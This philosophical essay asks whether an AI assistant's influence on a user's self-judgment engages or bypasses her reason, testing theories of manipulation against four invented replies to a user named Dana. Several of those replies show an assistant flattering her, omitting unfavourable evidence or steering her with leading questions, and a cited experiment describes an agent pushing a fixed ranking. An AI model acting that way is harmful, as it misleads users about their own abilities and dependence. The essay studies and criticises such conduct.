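# Reason-engaging and reason-bypassing influence: testing whether an AI assistant shapes its users' self-judgment legitimately

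## How an assistant shapes the way users judge their use of it

People ask AI assistants whether an essay has improved, whether they are ready for an exam, or whether they rely on the assistant too much. The answers can change their self-assessment, meaning their judgment of their own abilities, needs or progress, and of whether using the assistant is good for them. Teachers and therapists have this kind of influence too, and philosophers have long argued about when and by what means it is legitimate to change another person's mind. Two tests from that work apply fairly directly to assistants. Under both, an influence's legitimacy depends on how it worked. One test comes from the literature on persuasion and manipulation, and the other from the philosopher John Christman's theory of autonomy, or self-government.

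An invented case makes the tests easier to compare. Dana has written most of her work reports with an assistant for six months, and she asks it whether she has become a better writer or only dependent on it. The assistant could give one of four replies.

- Version A: It puts the drafts she wrote without help in order of date, bad ones included. Her structure has improved, her openings haven't, and two recent drafts are weaker than anything from the first month.
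- Version B: It praises her warmly. She has come such a long way, and knowing when to use a tool is a skill in itself. It cites nothing.
- Version C: It gives figures, all true. She finishes reports faster, and her colleagues send back fewer corrections. It also has figures that point the other way, and it leaves those out.
- Version D: It makes no claims and asks questions. What can she do now that she couldn't do in the spring? How did it feel to send off the last report? Don't most people who are good at their jobs use good tools? Each question is easy to answer in one direction only.

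In all four versions, Dana ends up sincerely saying that she endorses her reliance on the assistant. This is a reported endorsement, which is a user's statement that they approve of how they use or rely on an assistant.

### What the endorsement can and cannot show

When asked whether the assistant is good for her, Dana gives the same answer in every version, so her answer alone doesn't show which reply she got. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor equal to its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. Dana's endorsement is certain whether she got the careful comparison or the empty praise, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

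That is partly because the case fixes the ending in advance. A less artificial test is to change the facts but keep the assistant's way of replying the same. Suppose Dana's unaided drafts had become steadily worse. In version A she would have seen this and probably reached a different view. In version B she would have heard the same praise. In version C the assistant would have had to look harder for favourable figures, but it could usually find some in six months of records. The questions in version D don't depend on her drafts. So except in version A, her endorsement carries little information about what she is endorsing.

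Asking Dana to think again doesn't help much. If she does so in the same chat window, her second thoughts have the same source as her first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this difficulty for theories of autonomy that rely on a person's reflective approval of her own desires. If somebody has manipulated her, the judgments she makes about herself on reflection may be as tainted as the desires she is reflecting on.

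Her behaviour isn't independent evidence either. She opens the assistant every morning, but repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which adds that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Satisfaction ratings can also fail to reveal influence. In the experiment that *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes, an AI agent argued for a ranking fixed in advance. Personalization could change people's decisions without a corresponding change in how they rated the agent, and participants who noticed that it drew on their personal context still moved towards its ranking. Users can also give candid assistants lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that users rated an assistant instructed to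 put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than more agreeable assistants.

None of this makes Dana's endorsement false or any less hers. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a similar gap in a case without AI, in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026). A woman's family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She grows up sincerely wanting other people to have what they want, and she offers a visitor an ornament from her shelf. By the usual signs, the preference is her own: she says she has it, her other behaviour fits it, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks the visitor still does something wrong by taking the ornament, though less wrong than if she had never offered it. The content of her preference is unobjectionable, so the problem must lie in how she came to have it.

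The analogy is loose, since Pettigrew is writing about consent and unjust social pressure, and Dana's assistant doesn't threaten to punish her for anything. But one step in his argument still applies: a preference can't be faulty merely because something outside the person helped to form it, since that is true of nearly every preference. It is also true in version A, where the assistant changed Dana's mind at least as much as in the other three. Any relevant difference between the versions must therefore be in the kind of influence.

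### Why a good result does not settle it

Someone might object that all this matters only if Dana is harmed. Suppose she got the empty praise of version B and it happens to be right, because she has improved and is better off carrying on as she is. The assistant's reply would then pass a test based on outcomes.

Most philosophers who write on manipulation would resist judging influence by its outcome alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the case of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may do nothing wrong on balance, but it still seems that he would have done better to help her honestly, and a test based only on where Tonya ends up can't account for that. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, applies the same reasoning to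 chatbots that promote learning or healthier habits. Even if the goal is desirable, an ethical problem remains if the process bypasses the user's reasoning or consent. He also warns that routine reliance on persuasive systems may erode people's capacity for independent judgment. That harm would be especially awkward for Dana, because she would become less able to notice it as it got worse.

Dana would have received the praise in version B whatever her drafts were like, so if it is right this year, that is luck and gives her no reason to trust it next year. In version A, she could weigh honest evidence carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion, but that wouldn't show that the assistant had treated her badly.

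Outcome tests do have something going for them, mainly that lawmakers and experimenters can get a grip on outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that this leaves something out, and they separate process harm, which a manipulative attempt does to a person's deliberation, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and turns out badly for the person. They give two reasons for testing the process before release: a model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe at that stage, and it might predict later harm. Their own results on the second reason were mixed. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, on public policy, finance and health, they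 counted how often a model used manipulative cues, and they measured how far people's beliefs and actions moved compared with those of people who read static information cards. How often the model used the cues didn't consistently predict how much people moved. So one can't read the process off the result, at least in those domains. (The studies did not cover self-assessment.)

### Approval after the fact

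Another proposal is to see whether Dana is still content after a year. The idea has a history in the debate over paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom, and in 1977 Rosemary Carter developed this idea into a theory. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) reproduces her definition, under which a person consents afterwards if she says so explicitly, or if she is disposed to consent when asked or when she learns some relevant fact.

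Critics had largely dismissed this view by the time Chwang (2009) defended it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. Chwang argues that each standard objection applies equally to consent in advance, which everyone accepts. For example, people see the past too favorably, but they have the same bias about the future. Even so, he concedes the cases that matter for Dana. If a mad scientist brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards, their consent doesn't make what he did to them permissible, because he produced it by bypassing their rational processes.

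Chwang's first remedy is to let the opinion from before the brainwashing outweigh the opinion from after it. That won't work for Dana, who had no opinion on the question before she brought it to the assistant. Chwang sees the same problem with children whose parents raise them in a cult and who never had the chance to dissent. There he falls back on the claim that some causal routes to consent are legitimate and others aren't, and he leaves it to later theorists to work out which.

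Chwang also distinguishes consent from gladness. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you may be glad of the outcome and still demand the price of the bag. For Chwang, consent means not minding, in the sense of giving up the complaint. Dana reports approval, which is closer to gladness. So even if Chwang's defence of later consent succeeds, it doesn't obviously support a test by later approval.

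### Judging the process

The remaining option is a process test, which judges an influence by how it worked rather than by whether its result was good or the person later approved. To apply one, we need a way to distinguish the ways influence works. The usual starting point is a rough division into rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and that succeeds only if these hold up to the other person's scrutiny. Version A is close to a textbook case. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, and nothing like that happens to Dana. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Some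 tie it to bypassing reason, others to trickery or pressure, and a few doubt that any definition will fit all the cases.

The word "deliberately" is awkward for AI because an assistant may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its developers may never have meant it to flatter anyone. According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, one could drop the requirement of intent, say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the fault to designers who took too little care. Dana can mostly leave this question for later, because she wants to know what happened to her own judgment, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone planned it.

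Whether an assistant's influence on a user's judgment engages or bypasses reason depends on the part her rational capacities played. These are her capacities to assess and revise beliefs, weigh options, adjust values to new information and act on the resulting judgment. Reason-engaging influence changes a judgment by giving her considerations that she weighs, while reason-bypassing influence changes it without that weighing. How literally to take "bypassing" is disputed.

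Higher-order evidence complicates self-assessment in a way that it doesn't complicate most other subjects. It is evidence about how reliable a source is, or how reliable one's own judgment is, rather than about the matter itself. If a colleague mentions that the assistant praises everybody, Dana learns nothing about her reports but a good deal about how far to trust its praise. The assistant can also affect how she sees her own reliability. If it tells her that she has developed a fine eye for structure, it gives her a reason, good or bad, to trust her own judgment of her progress. Gaslighting is the opposite tactic, in which one person makes another doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his.

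The last distinction is between procedural and substantive views of autonomy. A person can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, as some addicted smokers are with regard to smoking, so we can ask just whether Dana's approval of her reliance is her own. On a procedural view, that depends on how she came to approve of it, or on whether her approval would survive reflection. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains that on this kind of view a person may hold any values, so long as she accepts them on her own, free of obstructions such as manipulation, coercion and psychological disturbance. Dana could therefore rely on the assistant for every report she writes, provided she came to approve of doing so in the right way. Substantive views add a requirement, typically that other people not control how she forms her desires and plans. On some of these views,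 even a free choice to live under someone else's authority isn't autonomous. If the requirement also covers control by assistants, very heavy reliance might count against Dana's autonomy whichever reply she got.

Pettigrew uses two cases to show that how social pressure shapes a person's values can affect whether their consent is effective. Holt never wanted children, has one under heavy social pressure, and comes to value being a parent through long attention to the child. Someone else agrees to a risky operation because everything her society has told her implies that a life without work is worthless. The pressure is unjust in both cases. Pettigrew thinks Holt's later consent to a second child is fully effective and the patient's consent to surgery isn't, because Holt had room to make up her own mind, while the patient had no access to other ways of thinking. Version C, whose figures are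 true but one-sided, puts Dana in a mild form of the patient's position.

Both tests for Dana's case are procedural. The first is whether the assistant changed her judgment through evidence and arguments she could scrutinize. The second, Christman's condition of historical non-alienation, is whether she would disown her endorsement if she reflected, without distortion, on how she came to hold it.

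## What it means for influence to bypass reason

Dana read every word of the praise in version B, understood it, took it as an answer to her question and changed her mind because of it. In one sense, then, she used her reason throughout. But the praise contained no fact about her writing, so in another sense she had nothing to reason from. Whether version B counts as reason-bypassing influence depends on what "bypassing" means, and philosophers have used the word in several ways.

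Most of them were trying to define manipulation, which affects how much their counterexamples prove. According to the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, people who say that manipulation bypasses reason often leave it unclear whether they are defining manipulation or only stating something true about it. A case of manipulation that doesn't bypass reason would refute the definition, but it could still be objectionable for an assistant to bypass Dana's reason. She needs a way to separate the careful comparison of her drafts from the empty praise, and a reason for drawing the line there, which is a little different from needing a definition of manipulation.

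### No use of reason at all

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason only if the person's rational capacities play no part in it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, illustrates this with Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment in which a man called Black can control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. In a similar case from Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists who brainwash a colleague into working harder. Subliminal advertising would be another example if it worked the way people imagine. A message too brief to notice would make you buy a Coke without your ever considering whether you wanted one. Hypnosis and conditioning are other common examples. The power of all these techniques is almost certainly wildly exaggerated, according to the encyclopedia's entry, so the clearest examples of bypassing are close to fictional.

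The philosopher Eric Cave has a slightly broader version. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which she consciously favours, from motives that move her without her awareness, and he calls influence through the latter "motive manipulation". Even this leaves out most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The encyclopedia's entry opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt and threatening to sulk. None of them completely bypasses her capacity to deliberate, so anyone who thinks manipulation requires complete bypassing has to say that Irving isn't manipulating her.

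Gorin's case Election shows why. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture at his public appearances, although he is very skeptical that any of it is true, and some people vote for him because they think he is like them. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters. Yet the plan would fail if they couldn't reason, because they have to notice the reference, infer that he shares their outlook and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

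An assistant's influence on self-assessment nearly always has this structure, because the user reads and interprets what the assistant writes. Dana infers from the warm reply that her writing has improved, much as the voters infer that Jones is devout. If bypassing reason meant that no reasoning took place at all, almost anything an assistant could write would pass the first test, including outright lies. That seems reason enough to look for another interpretation of bypassing.

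### Hidden influence

Perhaps manipulation gets past a person's conscious reasoning because she doesn't notice it. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, explains why this idea is attractive. A robber who demands your money or your life is doing something very different from a charity worker who tells you why you ought to donate, but you can see what both are doing. Manipulation seems covert by comparison. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an especially influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which works on people in a way they aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

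Many cases fit the definition. Priming, framing effects and many cognitive biases depend on fast, automatic processes that people can't observe in themselves. Misdirection and gaslighting are also hidden from their targets. If autonomy requires critical reflection on one's own motives, the definition also explains why manipulation would threaten autonomy, because people can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed.

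Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure don't fit the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If Irving sighs about everything he has done for Tonya, she will almost certainly notice. Some philosophers have responded that the intention behind the influence must be hidden, rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions other than his real ones. This is true of Iago, who wants Othello to think him a friend, but not of a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager wants. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods make his intentions deniable, but nagging doesn't obviously depend on that either.

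Some hidden influence, on the other hand, doesn't look like manipulation. Todd adapts an example of Joel Rudinow's in which a man at a fork in the road sends drivers who want to go to Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. He has certainly duped them, but Todd doubts that he has manipulated them. Todd guesses that the trick is too unsophisticated, since it requires no special knowledge of the drivers, only the knowledge that people generally believe what others tell them when nothing seems amiss. Version B is somewhat like this, because Dana asked a question and got the answer that everybody gets. Whether or not that counts as manipulation, the answer didn't help her judge her own situation.

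Dana can see the praise, but she can't see that it didn't depend on her drafts. She could find out by pasting in a page she knows is bad and seeing whether the assistant is just as warm about it. It's hard to say whether that means she could "easily" become aware of the influence. The answer would differ between users, since someone who has heard about flattering chatbots is more likely to try this test. On this definition, the same praise could be hidden influence on one user and open influence on another.

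That isn't absurd, because the forewarned user has higher-order evidence that the other user lacks. But being aware of an influence doesn't reliably stop it from working, as the personalization experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* showed. Version B also has a problem besides being hidden. A label reading "this assistant praises everyone" would help Dana discount the praise, but she still wouldn't learn anything about her writing.

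### Non-rational input

A looser reading doesn't require secrecy. An influence can leave a person deliberating, fully aware of what is going on, and still bypass *rational* deliberation by introducing something that isn't a reason. The encyclopedia's entry connects this reading with Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this reading, guilt trips count as manipulation even when they are open, and so does Version B if the pleasure of being praised changed Dana's mind.

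Much innocent behaviour also counts as bypassing reason. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet can move a smoker who learns nothing new from it. Appeals to the Golden Rule ask people to imagine being on the receiving end, and often work more through feeling than through facts. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for judging what she is like day to day. Todd gives the example of Jones, who wears cologne on a date hoping the other person will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why.

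One could call all of these manipulation and say that manipulation is often harmless, which is roughly Shlomo Cohen's view. He counts many small non-rational influences as manipulation, such as those that calm someone's insecurities and make a conversation less awkward, and he concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. This use of the word is coherent, but it doesn't help Dana, who would then want to know which manipulation is harmful.

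Todd's suggestions about the cologne are more useful. First, wearing it takes no special knowledge of the other person's psychology. Second, people who agree to go on a date know roughly what tactics to expect, so they can take precautions and can't complain much afterwards. Neither excuse fits an assistant well. An assistant that has handled Dana's reports for six months may have a lot of information about her, including what she is insecure about. There are also few settled conventions about how seriously to take an assistant's compliments. Dana knows to discount a salesman's claim that the coat suits her, and he knows that she does, but she has much less basis for judging the praise in version B.

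### Using reason badly

After the Election case, Gorin considers whether Jones, even if he did not bypass the voters' rational capacities, subverted them by engaging them in a way that made them work badly. Gorin judged that the dominant view among philosophers was that manipulation always either bypasses or subverts reason. He tests this view by trying wider and wider definitions of subversion.

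He begins with active interference, in which a manipulator interferes directly with someone to produce psychological states that keep her rational capacities from working properly. In Theater, your companion has grudgingly agreed to see a play with you. Halfway there, he sets off your compulsive tendency to check the stove, and you turn back, so the two of you miss the play, as he intended. You presumably still think going was a good plan, but you can't bring yourself to act on that judgment. In Legislation, officials want to pass a bill that will tighten their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They first frighten the public through a compliant media and then promote the bill as a security measure. Frightened people give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so the manipulation impairs how they weigh their reasons.

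This idea handles open pressure better than hiddenness did. Nagging can wear a person down until she does what she still thinks she shouldn't, and the capacity that fails then is the same one that fails in Theater. Robert Noggle has recently built a theory of manipulation partly on this idea. He holds that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment. It is too early to say whether the theory will convince many philosophers, and some nagging doesn't obviously work that way. A nagged parent who buys the phone to get a quiet house may have weighed the decision sensibly.

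Active interference is still too narrow an account of bypassing reason, as Gorin shows with Futile Treatment. Ms. Jackson is ninety, and her doctor, Dr. Rasmussin, expects her to live no more than six months. One of her lesser ailments is curable, but the treatment is very expensive and uses scarce resources that could go to a patient with longer to live. Dr. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it. Ms. Jackson is adamant that he should, because she thinks nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile. To avoid hurting her by telling her what he thinks, he says that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do. She concludes that it is too risky and "refuses" it, although he was never offering it.

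Dr. Rasmussin told the truth and didn't stir up a panic or a compulsion. He used a weakness people already had, their sensitivity to how a figure is framed. This certainly seems to be manipulation, and if it is, subversion can't require the manipulator to cause the malfunction.

Gorin therefore tries a definition based on what the rational capacities are for. On this definition, their function is to help a person achieve her own ends, given her beliefs, values and preferences, and someone subverts them by changing what underlies her behaviour through a process that impedes this function. Ms. Jackson wants the best chance of a longer and healthier life. By her own standards, it makes no sense to turn down a treatment because of how the doctor phrased a number, so he has subverted her capacities, regardless of who or what made her susceptible to phrasing.

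This reading fits version B fairly well. Dana asked her question because she wanted to find out whether she had improved. Most people like to hear that they have, and praise without content uses that liking without giving her anything to check the praise against. She may be worse off than before she asked, because having an answer makes her less likely to go back through her old drafts. Nobody at the company that built the assistant needs to have planted this weakness for praise. Version A helps her find out whether she has improved.

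Gorin has a counterexample to this definition too, and it has an uncomfortable parallel among users of assistants. A severely depressed patient can't bring herself to make a decision that agrees with her own considered judgments, so her doctor uses a framing effect to get her to make it. The framing leads her to the decision that her rational capacities would have led her to if she had been well. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong, not even something wrong that a greater good outweighs, because the patient isn't responding to reasons well enough and has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the decision.

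Suppose, similarly, that Dana is so hard on herself that no comparison of drafts could persuade her she had improved, but a few warm sentences lead her to a more accurate opinion. The sentences wouldn't be reason-engaging influence, since she weighed nothing, but it would be harsh to object to them. This excuse applies to fewer cases than it seems to, though. Gorin's doctor knows that the patient is depressed and what she would want if she weren't. An assistant that gives everyone the same praise isn't responding to Dana's condition, and most of the people it praises don't need the correction.

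The rational capacities may have a wider function than Gorin first allowed. A person can reason without error from beliefs or values she ought not to have, and a manipulator can exploit that. On the widest definition Gorin considers, the capacities exist to guide her towards whatever there is actually reason to do, whether or not her current beliefs and preferences reflect those reasons, and anything that impedes this subverts the capacities. Claudia Mills's view that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones points in this direction, and Gorin suggests adding manipulators who exploit a mistake the person has already made. He ultimately rejects even the widest definition because some manipulators use only good reasons and sound arguments.

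Later philosophers still hold that manipulation damages a person's response to reasons, but no longer claim that it bypasses her reason. In Massimo Renzo's version, as the encyclopedia's entry reports it, a person falls short when she fails to do what she has reason to do, and also when she does the right thing for the wrong reason. So even if Dana is better off carrying on with the assistant, she may have fallen short by approving of it because of a compliment. Renzo requires that the manipulator intend this, which makes his account hard to apply to software. But a person can hold a right conclusion for a wrong reason without anyone having intended it.

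A recurring complaint about accounts of this type is that "reasons" can mean objective, subjective, moral or prudential reasons, among others, and nobody can assess the account until its defender chooses a meaning. The complaint is less serious when people are judging their own abilities. Whether Dana has improved is a question of evidence, most of it in her drafts. Whether relying on the assistant is *good* for her is not only a question of evidence, because it depends partly on how much she cares about being able to write without it.

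### Emotions that fit the facts

The encyclopedia's entry presents a dilemma. If we take "bypassing" very literally, we miss most manipulation. If we loosen it to cover every non-rational influence, we condemn health warnings and dressing well for an interview. We could seemingly avoid this dilemma by no longer treating emotions as non-rational, and some critics think that philosophers have separated reason from emotion too sharply in any case. But we would then have to say which emotional appeals count as appeals to reason, which is very close to the question that the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer.

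The best available repair seems to be that an emotional appeal engages a person's reason when the emotion both fits the facts and bears on the question she is trying to settle. These conditions draw on a 1996 paper by Noggle, which proposes that beliefs, attention and emotions each have their own standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant, and an emotion if it isn't appropriate to the situation. On this view, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's mental states fall short.

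The conditions sort the examples fairly well. Fear is a fitting response to what smoking does to lungs, and it bears on whether to smoke, so the picture on the packet meets them even if the smoker already knew the facts. The picture makes her feel the force of something she had been ignoring. In Legislation, the danger may be real and the public's fear fitting, but if the bill does little except entrench the officials, the fear doesn't bear on whether to support it. Making someone feel guilty is only sometimes manipulative. If what Tonya plans to do is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty about it.

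The strength of an emotion matters as well as its kind, since a person can have good reason to be a little afraid but not to be terrified. Noggle's standard for attention helps us judge whether an emotion is too strong. An appeal can provoke a fitting emotion about a relevant fact and still go wrong if it draws attention away from other facts that matter more.

With the repair, the assistant in version A could warmly tell Dana that she has every reason to be proud of her structure, because it has improved and is part of what she asked about. In version B, the same sentence would come with no supporting reasons.

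Version B exposes a gap, however. Suppose Dana has improved. The pride she feels at the empty praise then fits the facts and bears on her question, so it meets both conditions. But the fit is a coincidence, because the assistant would have produced the same pride if she had got worse. We therefore need a requirement on the appeal as well as on the resulting emotion. The appeal should make her proud by showing her what there is to be proud of. Health warnings meet that requirement because the picture shows the disease, while praise such as "I am so impressed" doesn't show her what she did well.

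Philosophers who work with standards like Noggle's also disagree about whose standards apply. In Noggle's 1996 paper and in Mills's work, manipulation means trying to induce a state that the influencer regards as faulty. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the state really is faulty. The second approach is easier to apply to an assistant, which may have no opinion about how proud Dana should be, but it won't settle every case. Reasonable people will disagree about how much pride is fitting in a report she drafted with a machine's help, and inspecting her drafts won't resolve the disagreement. The repair replaces a general puzzle about bypassing with many smaller questions about which feelings fit which facts, and people already know how to argue about those questions.

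### Nudges

Influences that don't depend on emotion can also be hard to classify. Dr. Rasmussin's "10 percent don't survive" can work without frightening anyone, and is an example of what is now usually called a nudge. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately built into a decision to help people choose better. Some nudges only supply information or make it easier to understand. Even these can steer people, because someone has to select the information. Nutrition labels, for example, lead shoppers to think about health when they might have been thinking about taste. Other nudges work in ways that are less clearly connected to reasoning, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthy dishes at eye level.

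Defenders of nudges often point out that there is no neutral way to present a choice. A surgeon has to give the survival rate, the fatality rate, or both, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Any display puts something at eye level. Likewise, even in version A the assistant must open with either Dana's improved structure or her two recent failures, and the order may well affect how she takes the rest.

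The drafts have to appear in some order, but that doesn't make it fine to pick the order for its effect. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Jones, who is bound to bump into other passengers on a crowded subway car. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump, which Jones could have avoided. In version A, the assistant listed the drafts by date. That order will influence Dana somehow, but nobody chose it to produce a particular opinion.

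A more ambitious defence of nudges is that they don't bypass reason at all. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many of them give people higher-order evidence. When a competent organisation makes one option the default, or gives it the best position, it implicitly recommends that option. Someone who goes along with it is giving weight to the apparent opinion of people who probably know more than she does, which is often sensible. If Levy is right, the loose reading of bypassing is wrong about such nudges because they belong with advice, and not just because they are harmless.

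There are at least two ways to resist this. The first is to ask what a person's response depends on. If she is treating the default as advice, she should stop following it once she learns that someone set it at random, or that the organisation profits from it. If she keeps following it, she wasn't treating it as advice. Experiments would have to establish how many real nudges pass this test, and the answer probably differs between defaults, shelf positions and framed statistics.

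The second is that an implicit recommendation can be genuine and still mislead. In Futile Treatment, Dr. Rasmussin reveals that he is against the treatment by choosing the gloomy figure, and Ms. Jackson would be right to take a doctor's opinion seriously. But he is against it because she has little time left and other patients need the resources, while she hears a warning that the treatment is dangerous. The framing gives her evidence of his view but lets her mistake his reasons, which she would probably want to dispute if she knew them.

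Levy's argument could be used to defend version B. Dana might reason that approval from an assistant that has seen six months of her reports counts for something, even without details. That would be true if the approval varied with the quality of the reports, but in this case it doesn't, so it carries no more information as a recommendation than it did as an argument. A terse "yes, you've improved" would be better evidence than any amount of warmth if it came from an assistant that said "no" to people who hadn't improved.

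Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Some, including Sunstein, also think a manipulative nudge can be justified. Whether it is justified is a separate question from Dana's, since she could decide that an influence bypassed her reason and still forgive it.

### The wording of official rules

Developers train assistants to follow written standards, so they have had to put some of this into words. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It doesn't define bypassing, and deciding what counts as "illegitimate" takes a good deal of judgment, but the surrounding passages clarify much of what Anthropic means.

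Anthropic wants Claude to rely on evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and allows it to appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". These are nearly the same two conditions as fitting the facts and bearing on the question. Claude must not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", which would cover Futile Treatment, where the bias already existed. Anthropic also gives a rule of thumb that fits the hidden-influence reading: it is a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Anthropic therefore combines several of the philosophers' readings instead of choosing one. This seems sensible, since each reading has counterexamples when used alone, but Anthropic doesn't rank them for cases in which they conflict.

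Version A is plainly acceptable by this standard, but Version B isn't, most clearly because it breaks the rules on honesty and flattery. Anthropic tells Claude to engage critically instead of giving "empty validation", and to avoid sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy. The praise is also manipulation in Anthropic's sense if it exploits a weakness, and arguably it does, since it works through Dana's wish to hear good news.

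The constitution also gives the example of comforting someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude might say that hindsight creates a clarity that wasn't available at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. This framing is chosen partly for its effect on the owner's feelings. In Anthropic's account, it differs from deception because it shouldn't create a false impression, which selective emphasis can do. Version C could therefore count as deceptive, because its figures are true but one-sided.

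OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025, October 27 version), is less specific on this point. In its opening red-line principles, OpenAI undertakes not to let its models be used for "manipulation" or "for undermining human autonomy", but it doesn't define either term there. The reference to how models are used most naturally describes a person or organisation using a model on other people, and less obviously covers an assistant that flatters its own user unprompted. Version A doesn't conflict with this principle. The principle alone doesn't decide version B, so empty praise would have to be judged under the document's separate sections on truth-seeking and sycophancy.

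OpenAI revises the document often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section is closer to Dana's situation, but it addresses the effects the language might have, not whether it engages her reason. The most recent revision in the notes, dated August 18, 2026, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's summary mentions no change to the principle on manipulation. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents prescribe, so the wording is evidence of what the companies intend, not of how an assistant will treat Dana.

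The European Union's AI Act is binding law and sets a much higher bar. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, which are the philosophers' strictest case, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Version A falls far short of these conditions. Version B is very probably lawful too, because the praise isn't subliminal, it would be hard to show that it was purposefully manipulative, and an office worker who slightly overrates her reports hasn't suffered significant harm.

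## How good arguments can be used to manipulate

Version A, the dated comparison of Dana's drafts, has looked safe on every reading of "bypassing". It is tempting to conclude that an assistant can't go far wrong if it sticks to good evidence and sound arguments. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Rational persuasion engages a person's rational capacities.
2. Influence that engages a person's rational capacities respects that person.
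3. So it is legitimate to influence someone by sound argument.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because an argument can't rationally persuade people who don't follow it. Premise 2 is a more substantive claim, and many people find it attractive. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) starts from the related idea that engaging others in persuasion is an essential way of recognizing their rational agency. That could be true even if some persuasion is disrespectful, just as conversation can be essential to friendship even though some conversations are unfriendly. The conclusion also assumes that an argument that respects the listener has nothing else wrong with it.

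Gorin gives three cases in which somebody manipulates by rational persuasion. This seems impossible if manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion isn't. He suspects that reasoning like this helped convince philosophers that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason.

### Three cases against the inference

In Lucrative Suicide, Jacques has decided after long philosophical reflection that life would be meaningless without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he carries on. His cousin James, who stands to inherit a large sum when Jacques dies, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, intending that he accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself.

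James didn't stir up a panic or exploit a bias, and Jacques did what made sense given his own beliefs and values. James engaged his cousin's rational capacities, at least in the sense of letting them work as usual, yet it is very hard to see any respect in what he did. That counts against premise 2. But Jacques was arguably wrong to think that a godless life would be meaningless, or that suicide was the right response to one, so the reason James gave him explains his suicide but arguably doesn't justify it. One could therefore keep premise 2 by adopting the widest view of what the rational capacities are for, on which James did subvert them. The case is also so grim that it's hard to know how much of our reaction is to James's method and how much to his wanting his cousin dead.

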